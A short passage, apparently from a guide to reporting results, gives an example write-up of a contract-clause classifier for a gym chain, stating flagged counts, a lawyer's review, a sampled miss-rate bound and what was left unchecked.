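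For the gym chain, the main finding might read: "The classifier flagged 124 of 1,000 clauses a day, and our lawyer judged 18 of them potentially unfair. We found no unfair clauses in a random sample of 300 unflagged ones, so up to 1% of unflagged clauses may be unfair and recall may be as low as 67%. We did not check phone calls or the app's default settings."
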